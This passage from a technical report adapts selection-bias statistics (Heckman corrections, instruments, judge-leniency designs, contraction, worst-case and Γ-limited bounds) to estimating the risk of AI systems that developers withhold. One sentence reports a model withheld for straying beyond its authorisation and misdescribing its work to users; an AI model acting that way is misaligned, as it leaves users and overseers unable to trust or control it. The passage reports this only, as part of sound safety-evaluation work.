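Maximum likelihood can give implausible estimates when incidents are rare. Suppose the evaluator has only 50 candidates in each kind of month. The developer releases 25 in backlog months, with no incidents, and 40 in the other months, with 2 incidents. The best-fitting model has ρ = -1 and an incident rate of 24% among all candidates. But the data are less than three times as probable under that model as under one with ρ = 0 and an incident rate of about 3%.

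A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the evaluator sees the data. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a *posterior*, which describes which values are plausible given the data. A prior that makes values of ρ near -1 unlikely would stop two incidents from producing such an extreme estimate. The evaluator could base this prior on similar developers, or on how closely past release decisions followed internal test results.

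Geweke and colleagues used a *hierarchical prior* for hospital quality, which treats hospitals of the same size or ownership as likely to be similar and estimates from the data how similar they are. An evaluator could do the same for developers' values of ρ. A developer with three incidents would get an estimate close to the group's, while one with hundreds would get an estimate based mostly on its own record. The drawback is that a small developer with unusually good or bad judgement would look ordinary.

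A prior cannot replace an instrument. In the example with one release rate, suppose that the evaluator has separate priors for ρ and for the incident rate among released systems. The data then say nothing about ρ, and its posterior is the same as its prior. If we hold the visible rate at 2%, two reasonable priors give very different results:

| Prior on ρ | Middle estimate, all candidates | Full range |
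|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from -0.3 to 0.3 | 2% | 1.3% to 4% |
| Equally likely from -0.9 to 0 | 6% | 2% to 30% |

An evaluator who published only the 6% would be presenting an assumption about the developer as a finding.

The hospital study shows how to check this. Geweke and colleagues refitted their model with priors five times narrower and five times wider, and the resulting quality estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the originals. When they effectively removed distance, their instrument, from the model, the correlation fell to 0.34. Their results depended much more on the instrument than on the width of the priors, although individual hospitals could still change rank with a correlation of 0.80.

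Comparing the prior with the posterior also helps show how much the data changed an estimate. Geweke and colleagues split hidden severity into a part related to hospital choice and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. Their posterior mean for the variance of the related part was 8.7, roughly double the mean of about 4.3 implied by their prior. Because the prior mean was already high, the posterior mean alone would overstate the evidence of selection.

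An evaluator should publish the prior and posterior for ρ side by side, repeat the analysis with at least one prior that a sceptic would choose, and give the incident rate at several fixed values of ρ. Reporting the value of ρ at which the conclusion changes also helps. For example, with one release rate and a visible incident rate of 2%, the incident rate for all candidates exceeds 5% when ρ falls below about -0.4. A reader who knows the developer can then judge whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

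## Finding a source of variation that identifies the correction

The joint models recovered ρ in the running example only because a legal backlog produced two release rates for the same kind of candidate. An evaluator with real data has to find something else that changes the release rate without affecting risk, and most of the obvious options affect both.

### What an instrument must do

An instrument has to meet four requirements:

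| Requirement | In the backlog example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The backlog changes the release rate | Compare the release rates (50% and 80%) |
| Independence | Candidates are equally risky in months with and without a backlog | Compare everything recorded about them before the release decision |
| Exclusion | The backlog does not change a system's risk, its exposure or the reporting of incidents | Mostly by argument, though some violations leave traces |
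| Monotonicity | Any system released during a backlog would also have been released without one | Find out how the developer makes its decisions |

Relevance is easy to check because the check requires no outcome data, but a relevant instrument can still give an estimate too imprecise to be useful. With 50 candidates in each kind of month, release rates of 50% and 80% differ by more than three standard errors, yet the confidence interval for ρσ included zero.

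The evaluator can detect some violations from the share of all candidates that the developer releases and that then cause an incident. This share is 1% in backlog months and 4% in other months. It should not fall when the developer releases the same systems plus 300 more. If the 800 releases had caused only 2 incidents, at least one of the last three requirements would probably have failed. *Selection without Exclusion* (Honoré and Hu, 2020) mentions a test of instruments by Kitagawa that uses a similar comparison. The evaluator can also check systems that the developer releases regardless of the backlog, such as minor updates. If these cause fewer incidents in backlog months, the backlog is probably affecting risk directly.

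An instrument can pass both checks and still be invalid, and small violations bias the estimate more when the instrument is weak. Suppose engineers use the backlog to fix problems, which lowers every system's severity score by 0.1. In the continuous version of the example, the estimate of ρσ would then be -0.82 instead of -0.6. If the backlog changed the release rate only from 55% to 50%, the same 0.1 reduction would make the estimate about -1.9.

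### Candidates in AI release

**Shortage of serving capacity.** Developers need many chips to run a model for the public. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes outages and cancelled or scaled-back products, so shortages seem to affect what companies offer.

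The main problem is that a model's need for capacity may be correlated with its danger. Larger models cost more to run and are often more capable, which can make them more dangerous. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, Anthropic accidentally published a draft post in which it described Claude Mythos as very expensive to serve and said the model would have to become much more efficient before any general release. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that after Anthropic restricted the model, some sceptics suspected the company simply lacked the capacity to meet demand. Anthropic said that its only motive was safety. Outsiders had no way to separate the two explanations.

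An evaluator should therefore look for changes in a developer's total capacity, such as a delayed data centre, and compare models of similar size. US restrictions on computing outside China are one such change. They could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 from November 2026 to 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot AI's releases from six months to a year or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). But developers also use chips for training and safety tests, so a long shortage can change the candidate models.

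**Dates when a legal duty begins.** Developers may rush a system out before a new law applies, or hold it back until the paperwork is ready. Governments choose these dates, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how risky one developer's current candidates are. But many such laws are meant to reduce risk. If a law requires new tests or safeguards, the systems released under it should be safer.

A duty to report incidents would raise the visible incident rate even if the risk stayed the same, so a duty that only adds paperwork before launch would be a better instrument. The evaluator would still need a comparison group, such as developers too small for the law to cover, because AI systems can change a lot from year to year.

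In a randomised staged rollout, a developer gives a new system to some customers before others, choosing the early customers at random. An evaluator can then measure the effect of access on those customers. The rollout does not help with withheld systems, because every customer in it gets the same released system.

To create an instrument, the developer would have to randomise between candidates, for example by drawing lots to decide which borderline systems to release. This guarantees independence, but exclusion could still fail if the developer monitored the chosen systems more closely or fixed their flaws between stages.

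Real rollouts may be far from random. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns. If officials approve the safest customers first, the early stages will have fewer incidents for that reason alone.

Some internal reviewers are stricter than others, so a developer that assigns systems to them in rotation creates variation in release that is unrelated to risk. However, strict reviewers may also demand improvements. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Engineers can act on such specific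 feedback, so a system that a strict reviewer eventually approves may be safer than the original version.

A competitor's launch may push a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back, but it may also push the developer to cut testing short. МК's *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times report, says that OpenAI's managers sped up testing to meet planned release dates, although two employees had warned that oversight of the tests was inadequate.

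Shorter testing leaves more flaws in the released systems and gives the developer less private information. ρ would then be closer to 0 after a rival's launch than at other times, and a model that assumes a single ρ would be wrong. The rival's product may also draw away users, which changes exposure.

Random selection between candidates is the most credible of the five, but it requires the developer's cooperation. Among the events a developer doesn't control, a sudden change in total capacity seems the most promising, provided the developer had finished building and testing the candidates before it happened.

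### Howe's experiments

Howe also ran the simulations described earlier without an instrument. The outcome followed a wavy curve plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that a case entered the data fell from about 95% at one end of the curve to about 5% at the other. Howe ran eight simulations per setting. The table shows how often 90% prediction intervals contained the true outcome when ρ was 0.9, for the kinds of case with at most a 30% chance of selection:

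| Method | With an instrument | Without an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of neural networks | 64% | 29% |
| Two-step Heckman correction | 89% | 40% |
| Maximum likelihood Heckman correction | 89% | 85% |

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Here all the networks learned the same biased curve, so their predictions agreed despite the error. Their average prediction was off by 0.44, almost as much as the standard deviation of the noise. When ρ was 0.6, their intervals still covered 78% of outcomes, and when ρ was 0 there was no problem.

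The two-step method's average error was 0.002 with an instrument and 0.78 without one. The 85% coverage for maximum likelihood is misleading, because its average error without an instrument was 0.58 and it estimated ρ as 0.14 instead of 0.9. The networks in that ensemble disagreed so widely that their intervals usually included the truth anyway, so an evaluator who checked only coverage would have thought the method worked.

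Howe then took real data on Californian house prices and wine quality and hid half of the cases using a known rule that included an instrument. At a ρ of 0.8, the two-step method had the smallest calibration error (the gap between nominal and actual coverage) of any method trained on only the selected cases. Its error was 0.05 for houses and 0.14 for wine, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for the ordinary ensemble. Even networks trained on all the cases produced intervals that were too narrow for wine, because the noise in those data is not normal. Howe created the selection in both datasets, so the results do not show how often real selection follows the model.

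The benchmark study shows what can happen with real selection and no instrument. Researchers choose which benchmarks to include in a paper, so their scores on the others are missing. Howe took results from Papers with Code, a public database, and used the eight most-reported benchmarks for each task. The 13 models mentioned earlier predicted a paper's score from its other scores and the benchmark, and in 8 of them the estimate of ρ was 1 or -1. The other estimates differed in sign, including 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks and -0.90 for machine translation. Howe suggests that page limits at conferences or the release dates of datasets might serve as instruments.

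### Why correct weights do not help

In Howe's simulations, as noted earlier, reweighting with the exact selection probabilities lowered coverage from 64% to 43%.

In the running example, all 1,000 candidates look identical and each has a 50% chance of release, so reweighting gives each released system a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The 500 released systems then count as 1,000, and their 10 incidents count as 20. The estimated rate is still 2%, although the true rate is 10%, because reweighting can change the mix of visible kinds of system but not the incident rate within a kind.

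If the evaluator pools the two kinds of month, reweighting makes the estimate worse. There are 50 incidents among 1,300 released systems, a rate of 3.8%. The correct weights are 2 for backlog months and 1.25 for the others, which gives 10 × 2 + 40 × 1.25 = 70 incidents among 2,000 candidates, or 3.5%. The estimate falls because reweighting counts the backlog months more heavily, and the developer was most selective in those months.

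Weights based on hidden risk would work, but the evaluator would already have to know ρ to calculate them. In backlog months, the weights would be 4.3 for a system with a severity of 1 and 1.3 for one with a severity of -1.

### Relying on the shape of the normal curve

The Heckman model can produce an estimate without an instrument because it assumes the unobservables are normally distributed. Selection skews a normal distribution, so the model treats any skew among released systems as evidence of selection.

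This evidence is very weak. In the running example, a ρ of -0.6 gives the severity scores of the 500 released systems a skewness of only -0.07, where 0 means perfect symmetry. The standard error for a sample that size is 0.11. The evaluator would need nearly 10,000 released systems for an 80% chance of detecting the skew. Even then, a developer with no private information could produce almost the same data if severity were slightly skewed to begin with.

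The two-step method cannot use this evidence when the only explanatory variable has two values, such as chatbot or agent, because the inverse Mills ratio then also has only two values. Maximum likelihood can still give an answer, but Honoré and Hu call it fragile. When they tried it on men's wages with one such variable, the software failed to converge.

There is no theoretical reason why severity scores for AI systems should follow a normal curve, so an estimate that depends on normality alone should not influence a release decision.

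### Kinds of system that developers almost always release

If a developer releases nearly every system of some kind, selection can hardly bias the record for that kind. For example, if it released 99% of its minor updates, with a true incident rate of 10% and a ρ of -0.6, the visible rate would be 9.4%. Economists call relying on such groups identification at infinity, because in the Heckman model the chance of release reaches 100% only when zα is infinite.

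An instrument can have the same effect. *Inference for best linear approximations to set identified functions* (2012) notes that if some value of the instrument makes selection certain, the data determine the outcome distribution without any assumption about its shape. For example, a developer might release every candidate of a certain kind in months without a backlog.

Developers plausibly release almost all of their minor updates, and an evaluator with a full list of candidates could check this. But the result applies to minor updates, while regulators are more likely to worry about powerful new agents. To extend it to agents, the evaluator would have to know how much riskier they are, which is usually what the evaluator is trying to find out. The estimate is also imprecise because it relies only on systems that were almost certain to be released. Pan and Zhang (2024) note in *Locally robust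 estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* that such estimates improve more slowly than usual as the sample grows.

### Honoré and Hu's bounds

Honoré and Hu drop the assumption of normality and accept a range of answers. Their method compares kinds of system with different release rates. Suppose again that chatbots and agents have the same true mean severity of 0, and that the developer releases 80% of its chatbots and 50% of its agents. The evaluator would take three steps:

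1. Draw a curve of the severity scores of released agents, scaled so that the area under it is 0.5. Do the same for chatbots, with an area of 0.8.
2. Slide the agents' curve sideways by some amount, which represents a possible difference in true severity. At the correct amount, it must lie on or below the chatbots' curve everywhere, because the developer's rule for chatbots is looser and removes fewer of them at every level of severity.
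3. Keep every amount that passes this test.

In the example, the test does not rule out differences from 0 to 0.48, with chatbots as the more severe kind. The true difference, 0, is at one end of the range, and Honoré and Hu prove that this is always the case when the unobservables are normal and correlated. But only extremely high or low scores rule out differences just outside the range, so real data would give wider bounds.

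The method depends on three assumptions:

- **The release rule is linear.** The developer adds up a weighted score from the visible variables and the unobservables, and releases the system if the total is high enough. This is doubtful if the developer has special rules for some combinations, such as agents with strong cybersecurity skills.
- **The unobservables have the same distribution for every kind of system.** This is hard to believe for chatbots and agents, because agents can do more and their severity probably varies more.
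- **The difference between kinds is the same for every system.** This is also doubtful, since access to tools may matter little for a weak model and a lot for a strong one. Honoré and Hu (2021), in *Sample Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions*, extend their approach to effects that vary.

The bounds can be narrow with enough data. Honoré and Hu estimated the wage gap between third-generation Mexican-American women and non-Hispanic white women from a survey of almost 130,000 women, a far larger sample than any AI evaluator has of candidate systems. The bounds on the difference in log wages ran from -0.086 to -0.080, with a 95% confidence interval of -0.107 to -0.046. Heckman's two-step estimate was -0.013, which made them doubt that the unobservables were normally distributed.

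### Release rules that are not linear

Two more recent papers get a single answer without an instrument by assuming that the outcome equation is linear and the release rule is not. Pan and Zhang estimate the release rule with machine learning, while Kim and Lee (2026), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, use flexible curves.

For example, suppose a developer scores its systems from 0 to 10 for capability and releases 80% of those in the middle. It releases only 50% of the systems that score 2, because few customers want them, and 50% of those that score 8, because they worry its safety team. If each point of capability adds 0.1 to severity, the true mean severities at these two scores are 0.2 and 0.8. With ρσ at -0.6, selection lowers both by 0.48, so the released systems average -0.28 and 0.32. The gap of 0.6 over six points gives the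 correct effect of 0.1 per point. The evaluator doesn't need to know the size of the selection effect, because it is the same at equal release rates and cancels out of the difference.

The non-linear release rule is the most believable assumption here. An evaluator can test it on the full list of candidates by checking whether non-linear terms improve predictions of release. Kim and Lee found strong evidence of non-linearity in American employment data similar to Honoré and Hu's. For men, their estimate of the ethnic wage gap was -0.089, outside the range of -0.114 to -0.103 that they calculated with Honoré and Hu's method. The two methods make opposite assumptions about the release rule, so an evaluator should run this test before choosing between them.

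The other assumptions are much less believable for AI. Equal release rates imply equal selection effects only if the developer's reasons for withholding systems are similarly related to hidden risk. In the example, the developer withholds the weak systems for commercial reasons and the strong ones for safety reasons. If ρ were 0 for the weak systems, their mean would be 0.2 instead of -0.28, and the estimated effect of capability would be 0.02 per point instead of 0.1.

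The outcome equation may not be linear either. Severity could rise sharply once a model can carry out attacks without help, and the developer would probably become more cautious at the same point. The estimated selection effect would then include part of that rise in severity. Adding non-linear terms to the outcome equation would reduce this error, but they would also absorb the non-linearity that the method needs.

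Like Kim's method for Korean graduates' wages, both methods can estimate differences between systems but not the overall level of risk. Neither can therefore replace the visible incident rate of 2% with a corrected rate for all 1,000 candidates. Kim and Lee cite earlier methods that can recover the level, but these need both an instrument and cases that were almost certain to be selected.

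## Comparing decision makers who release at different rates

When a developer assigns candidate systems to internal reviewers by rota, the choice of reviewer can serve as an instrument, as a legal backlog can. A lenient reviewer releases some systems that a strict one would withhold, and the outcomes of those systems fill part of the gap in the strict reviewer's record. Researchers developed this approach to selective labels largely with bail data, because courts often assign defendants to judges by rota and some judges release far more people than others.

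In the running example, suppose a strict reviewer receives 1,000 candidates and releases 500, which cause 10 incidents. A lenient reviewer receives another 1,000 and releases 800, which cause 40. The lenient reviewer releases 300 more systems, and there are 30 more incidents, so the marginal systems have an incident rate of 30/300, or 10%. Unlike the joint models, this calculation needs no normal distribution, copula or prior.

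Sampling error is still a problem. The 95% confidence interval for the marginal rate runs from about 5% to 15%, and with only 50 candidates per reviewer, the interval would include zero.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, wanted to compare predictive models with human decision makers. A model may recommend releasing someone whom a judge jailed, and nobody knows what that person would have done. Their technique, called contraction, avoids this problem by only ever shortening the most lenient decision maker's list of releases:

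1. Find the decision maker with the highest release rate and take all the cases assigned to that person.
2. Use the model to rank the cases this person released by predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest cases until the rest make up the same share of all assigned cases that a stricter decision maker releases.
4. Count the bad outcomes among the remaining cases and divide by the number of assigned cases.
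5. Compare the result with the stricter decision maker's bad outcomes, also divided by all assigned cases.

Suppose an evaluator runs a new automated safety test on the lenient reviewer's 800 releases. Removing the 300 systems with the worst scores leaves 500, the number the strict reviewer released. If the scores were random, about 25 of the 40 incidents would remain. If 16 remained, the test would provide useful information about risk, but the strict reviewer would still have done better, with 10 incidents.

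The 500 remaining systems have passed both the lenient reviewer and the test, so the result describes the two combined. The test alone might approve some of the 200 systems that the lenient reviewer withheld, and contraction cannot show how those would turn out. For the same reason, contraction cannot evaluate any release rate above 80%. It is also imprecise when the most lenient decision maker has handled few cases, because the model's score depends only on that person's cases.

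### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied contraction to 554,689 bail cases in New York City, where judges had released about 74% of the defendants. The researchers trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, and they sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. They started with the defendants the most lenient group had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched the release rate of each stricter group.

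For the same number of extra people in jail, the algorithm prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges did. Those judges had jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest ones.

The study's best-known figures come from a separate simulation, in which the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the contraction results because the simulated rule released some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released.

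A judge who jails someone with a low predicted risk may be making a mistake, or may know something that the data do not record. A report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) allows for this by revisiting the same cases with a model of judges who predict risk accurately from the recorded characteristics and additional information about the case, then decide according to their own preferences. The report counts decisions as systematic mistakes only if no such judge would make them. An evaluator should give a developer's reviewers the same benefit of the doubt, because a reviewer who overrules a good test score may have seen a problem that the test does not measure.

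### Extrapolating to full release

Neither contraction nor the marginal rate covers the 200 systems that even the lenient reviewer withholds, so to estimate the risk of all 1,000 candidates, the evaluator has to guess what would happen if a reviewer released everything.

The simplest estimate extends a straight line through the incident rates among released systems. The incident rate rises from 2% to 5% as the release rate rises from 50% to 80%, or one percentage point for every ten. At full release the line reaches 7%, or 70 incidents, but the true number is 100.

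The line is wrong because it assumes that the risk of the next system to be released rises at a steady pace. If p is the share released and the incident rate among released systems is a + bp, incidents make up ap + bp² of all candidates. The next system's risk is the slope of that curve, a + 2bp. Here a is -3% and b is 10%. In the normal model behind the example, the next system's risk accelerates instead:

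| Share already released | Risk of the next system, straight line | Risk of the next system, true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5% |
| 80% | 13% | 17% |
| 99% | 17% | 56% |

The error shrinks if some reviewer releases nearly everything. A third reviewer who released 950 of 1,000 candidates would have about 76 incidents, a rate of 8%. A line through the two most lenient reviewers would then predict about 9% at full release.

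*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used this kind of extrapolation on New York data to test whether judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. The test required the average risk of all defendants in each group, including those in jail. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges, each of whom had at least 100 cases.

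A "supremely lenient" judge who released nearly everyone would have revealed these averages directly, but New York had no such judge. Arnold and colleagues therefore plotted each judge's rate of misconduct among released defendants against the judge's release rate, after adjusting both for the court and the time of the hearing. They fitted three kinds of curve and read off the value at a release rate of 100%:

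| Curve | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 |

The local linear curve relies mainly on the most lenient judges, so it depends less on assumptions about how strict judges behave. The choice of curve changed the result. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Unequal treatment of equally risky people explained 79% of that difference with the first two curves and 62% with the local linear curve. Arnold and colleagues used 62% as their main estimate because it was the most conservative.

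They also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could check. They predicted misconduct for every defendant, including those in jail, from recorded characteristics such as criminal history. They then extrapolated the average prediction from released defendants to all defendants and compared the result with the true average prediction. All three curves gave estimates close to the true average. The local linear curve's 95% interval contained it for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants.

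An AI evaluator could run the same check with any test the developer applies to every candidate, such as a simulated deployment. Passing the check would be encouraging, but hidden risk might still follow a different curve from the risk the test measures.

Extrapolation is also easier for bail than for AI. About a third of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, so each judge's misconduct rate is based on many bad outcomes. Some judges had adjusted release rates above 90%, so estimating what would happen if everyone were released required little extrapolation.

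### When decision makers rank cases differently

The marginal rate of 10% relies on the assumptions of random assignment, the exclusion restriction and monotonicity. Monotonicity here means that all reviewers rank the cases in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release.

Chance assignment and the exclusion restriction are plausible for New York bail. Judges work rotating shifts, and most defendants appear in court soon after arrest, so lawyers and police have little opportunity to choose the judge. Arnold and colleagues found no significant overall relationship between a judge's leniency and defendants' characteristics, although the result for Black defendants was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.10). Bail judges make only one decision in a case and do not handle the later trial, which limits the other ways they can affect defendants. Arnold and colleagues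 still call the exclusion restriction fundamentally untestable.

The common ordering is harder to believe, because some people are better at recognising risk than others. In the running example, suppose the strict reviewer is unchanged but the lenient one has no insight into hidden risk (ρ = 0) and releases 800 systems, which cause 80 incidents. The evaluator would calculate a marginal incident rate of 70/300, or 23%, although loosening the strict reviewer's own rule would add systems with a rate of only 10%.

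If the lenient reviewer were instead exceptionally skilled, with a ρ of -0.9, the 800 releases would cause only about 9 incidents, one fewer than the strict reviewer's 500 releases. The calculated marginal rate would then be slightly below zero. The evaluator would at least notice that something was wrong, because a negative rate is impossible, whereas a rate of 23% would look reasonable.

The same problem appears in real data on radiologists. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The data covered 4.67 million X-rays, according to Health Imaging. Clearing a patient of pneumonia is like releasing an AI system, and a missed case is like an incident. If all radiologists ranked patients in the same order, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. But Chan reports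 in *Selection with Skills* that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also missed more cases among the patients they cleared.

Skill can explain this pattern. Radiologists appear to regard missing a case as worse than diagnosing a healthy patient. Less skilled radiologists therefore diagnose more patients as a precaution but still miss more cases, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*. In an earlier version of the study, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. For missed diagnoses, the share was 78%, according to Health Imaging. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) also warn that research designs using the assignment of decision makers as an instrument can be highly misleading if they ignore skill.

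An unskilled but cautious AI reviewer could likewise withhold many systems and still approve more that cause incidents than a lenient colleague does. A regulator who ordered all reviewers to be equally strict would not address the lack of skill. Chan and colleagues found that policies that improved radiologists' skill worked better than uniform guidelines.

Their remedy is a model in which each radiologist has both a threshold and a level of skill. In the running example, each reviewer would have a separate ρ. The model would then have five unknowns (two cut-offs, two values of ρ and the overall incident rate), but the data provide only four proportions. For example, the counts would fit a world in which 5% of all candidates are dangerous, the strict reviewer has a ρ of about -0.4 and the lenient one has no insight.

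Each additional reviewer adds two proportions and two unknowns, so there are still more unknowns than proportions. Chan and colleagues therefore describe skill and preferences as partially identified. A researcher can learn more by assuming that all decision makers' skills and thresholds come from one common distribution, described by a few numbers. Arnold and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the New York judges, but only to study why judges discriminated.

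Their estimates of average risk do not require a common ordering. They show that in a simple model where judges differ in skill, a straight line gives the right answer at full release if average skill is the same among strict and lenient judges. If average skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, a quadratic works. Differences in skill therefore matter less when the evaluator has many decision makers, because individual differences can average out around the curve, which they cannot do with only two reviewers.

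### Newer methods for more decision makers and more variables

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of decision makers as an instrument without assuming any particular distribution. They show exactly when a simple formula gives the average risk of all cases, including those nobody released. With two reviewers, the formula divides the difference in incidents by the difference in releases, which is 30/300 in the running example. It gives the right average if a case's hidden risk is unrelated to how much its chance of release depends on the reviewer.

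This condition happens to hold in the example because the marginal systems have the same 10% rate as all candidates. If the lenient reviewer had released only 600 systems, with 17 incidents, the formula would have given 7%. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong and derive bounds for when it fails.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a similar position on evaluating algorithms. When the decision maker has information that is missing from the data, it gives only a range for certain measures of error. A single value requires selection on observables and some chance of release for every kind of case.

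*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) covers data with many recorded variables. It keeps the two equations of the bivariate probit but does not assume a normal distribution. The method first estimates how each variable affects the chance of release. One version then compares released cases that have similar release scores and similar risk scores, and adjusts the weights in the risk score until the score predicts the outcomes well. Selection should affect these cases about equally, so it does not distort the weights.

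The method assumes that the unobservables are independent of all the recorded variables. Like the earlier methods that do not specify a distribution, it cannot estimate the overall level of risk. An evaluator with thousands of cases could still use it to learn which features of an AI system predict incidents.

All these methods have trouble with cases that every decision maker withholds. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose treating the experts' agreement as the outcome. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learned the outcome only for calls they investigated. The researchers recorded a call as harmless if calls of its kind had less than a 5% chance of being investigated.

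This made little difference on the real data, because few calls were that clear-cut. It helped a great deal on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed those outcomes so that the staff's confident rejections were correct. The experiment therefore could not show whether real experts are usually right when they agree.

For AI release, the assumption could be badly wrong. If an evaluator counts all 200 systems that both reviewers would withhold as dangerous and adds them to the 40 visible incidents, the overall rate comes to 24%. But 140 of the 200 would have caused no incident. Reviewers can agree to withhold a system because they share a worry, even if that worry is usually unfounded.

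### Who could play the part of the judges in AI

Comparisons between AI companies do not satisfy the assumptions. Each developer builds its own systems, so a lenient developer might have more incidents because its models are more capable or its customers more careless. There are also too few leading developers to fit a curve or to average out differences in skill.

Reviewers within one firm are a better match, if the firm assigns candidates by rota and records every first decision. A team whose system is rejected must not be able to take it to another reviewer. Strict reviewers may also demand improvements, so the evaluator needs outcomes for the version that the reviewer first saw. If that version was never released to the public, the evaluator could use results from a simulated deployment instead of incidents.

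A firm, unlike a court, can test whether two reviewers rank candidates in the same order by having both review some of the same candidates independently. If they do, then of 100 candidates from the running example, both reviewers should approve 50, only the lenient one should approve another 30, and neither should approve the last 20. If the strict reviewer approved several systems that the lenient one rejected, their rankings would differ. This is likely when one specialises in cybersecurity and the other in child safety.

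The number of decisions required is a bigger obstacle. To estimate the marginal rate to within two percentage points, each reviewer in the example would need about 5,300 candidates. No developer has that many new models, and senior executives probably make the most important release decisions themselves. The method is therefore better suited to routine updates, and an evaluator should not assume that the marginal rate for those updates also holds for a model such as Mythos Preview.

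Marketplaces for AI agents and apps could supply more data. A platform that reviews thousands of outside submissions can assign each one nearly at random, by giving it to the next available reviewer. Developers that limit dangerous abilities to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra, could also supply data, because their staff must decide which applicants to trust. The evaluator could compare misuse among customers approved by strict and lenient staff, but this would measure the risk of admitting more customers to one system, not the risk of releasing more systems.

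Sometimes several decision makers judge the same system, as when two cloud providers decide whether to host a model, or regulators in two countries decide whether to allow it. The evaluator then doesn't need random assignment to make the systems comparable, and can look up how systems that one decision maker blocked performed where the other allowed them. But the two settings may have different users, safeguards and reporting rules, so an incident rate from one may not hold in the other.

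## Bounds and sensitivity analysis without an instrument

Many evaluators will have no instrument such as a legal backlog, a rota of reviewers or a second regulator. They can still use one developer's release rate and the record of its released systems to work out which incident rates are possible, first with no assumption about the withheld systems and then with a stated limit on how much riskier those systems may be than the released ones.

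### Worst-case bounds

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the basic range from the law of total probability:

overall rate = (released rate × share released) + (withheld rate × share withheld)

The evaluator knows every term except the withheld rate. Setting that rate to 0% and then to 100% gives the *worst-case bounds*, which are 1% and 51% in the running example. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that these bounds give the widest range consistent with the data because they require no assumptions.

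The width of the range equals the share of systems withheld, so a higher release rate can narrow it, but more data of the same kind cannot. Under the looser rule, the evaluator sees 40 incidents among 800 systems and lacks outcomes for the other 200, so the overall rate is between 4% and 24%. That range excludes the 2% estimated from the record under the present rule. If the developer released 950 systems and 76 caused an incident, the range would be 7.6% to 12.6%.

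### A limit on hidden risk

Few people would believe that all 500 withheld systems are dangerous. An evaluator can express this with Γ, an assumed limit on how far the odds of an incident may differ between withheld and released systems that look alike. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If p is the released rate and q the withheld rate, the assumption is

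1/Γ ≤ [q/(1 - q)] / [p/(1 - p)] ≤ Γ

Solving for q gives the highest and lowest withheld rates that the assumption permits:

- **Highest:** Γp / (1 - p + Γp)
- **Lowest:** p / (p + Γ(1 - p))

With p = 2% and Γ = 5, the rate among withheld candidates is at most 0.10/1.08, or 9.3%. Half of the candidates are withheld, so the overall rate is at most (2% + 9.3%)/2, or 5.6%.

| Γ | Withheld rate | Overall rate |
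|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 1.5% to 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.4% to 9.3% | 1.2% to 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% to 16.9% | 1.1% to 9.5% |
| 11 | 0.2% to 18.3% | 1.1% to 10.2% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 1% to 51% |

At Γ = 1, withheld systems are exactly as risky as released ones that look the same, which is selection on observables. The true withheld rate of 18% requires a Γ of about 11. An evaluator who chose Γ = 10 might have thought it generous, but the resulting bounds would still have excluded the true overall rate of 10%.

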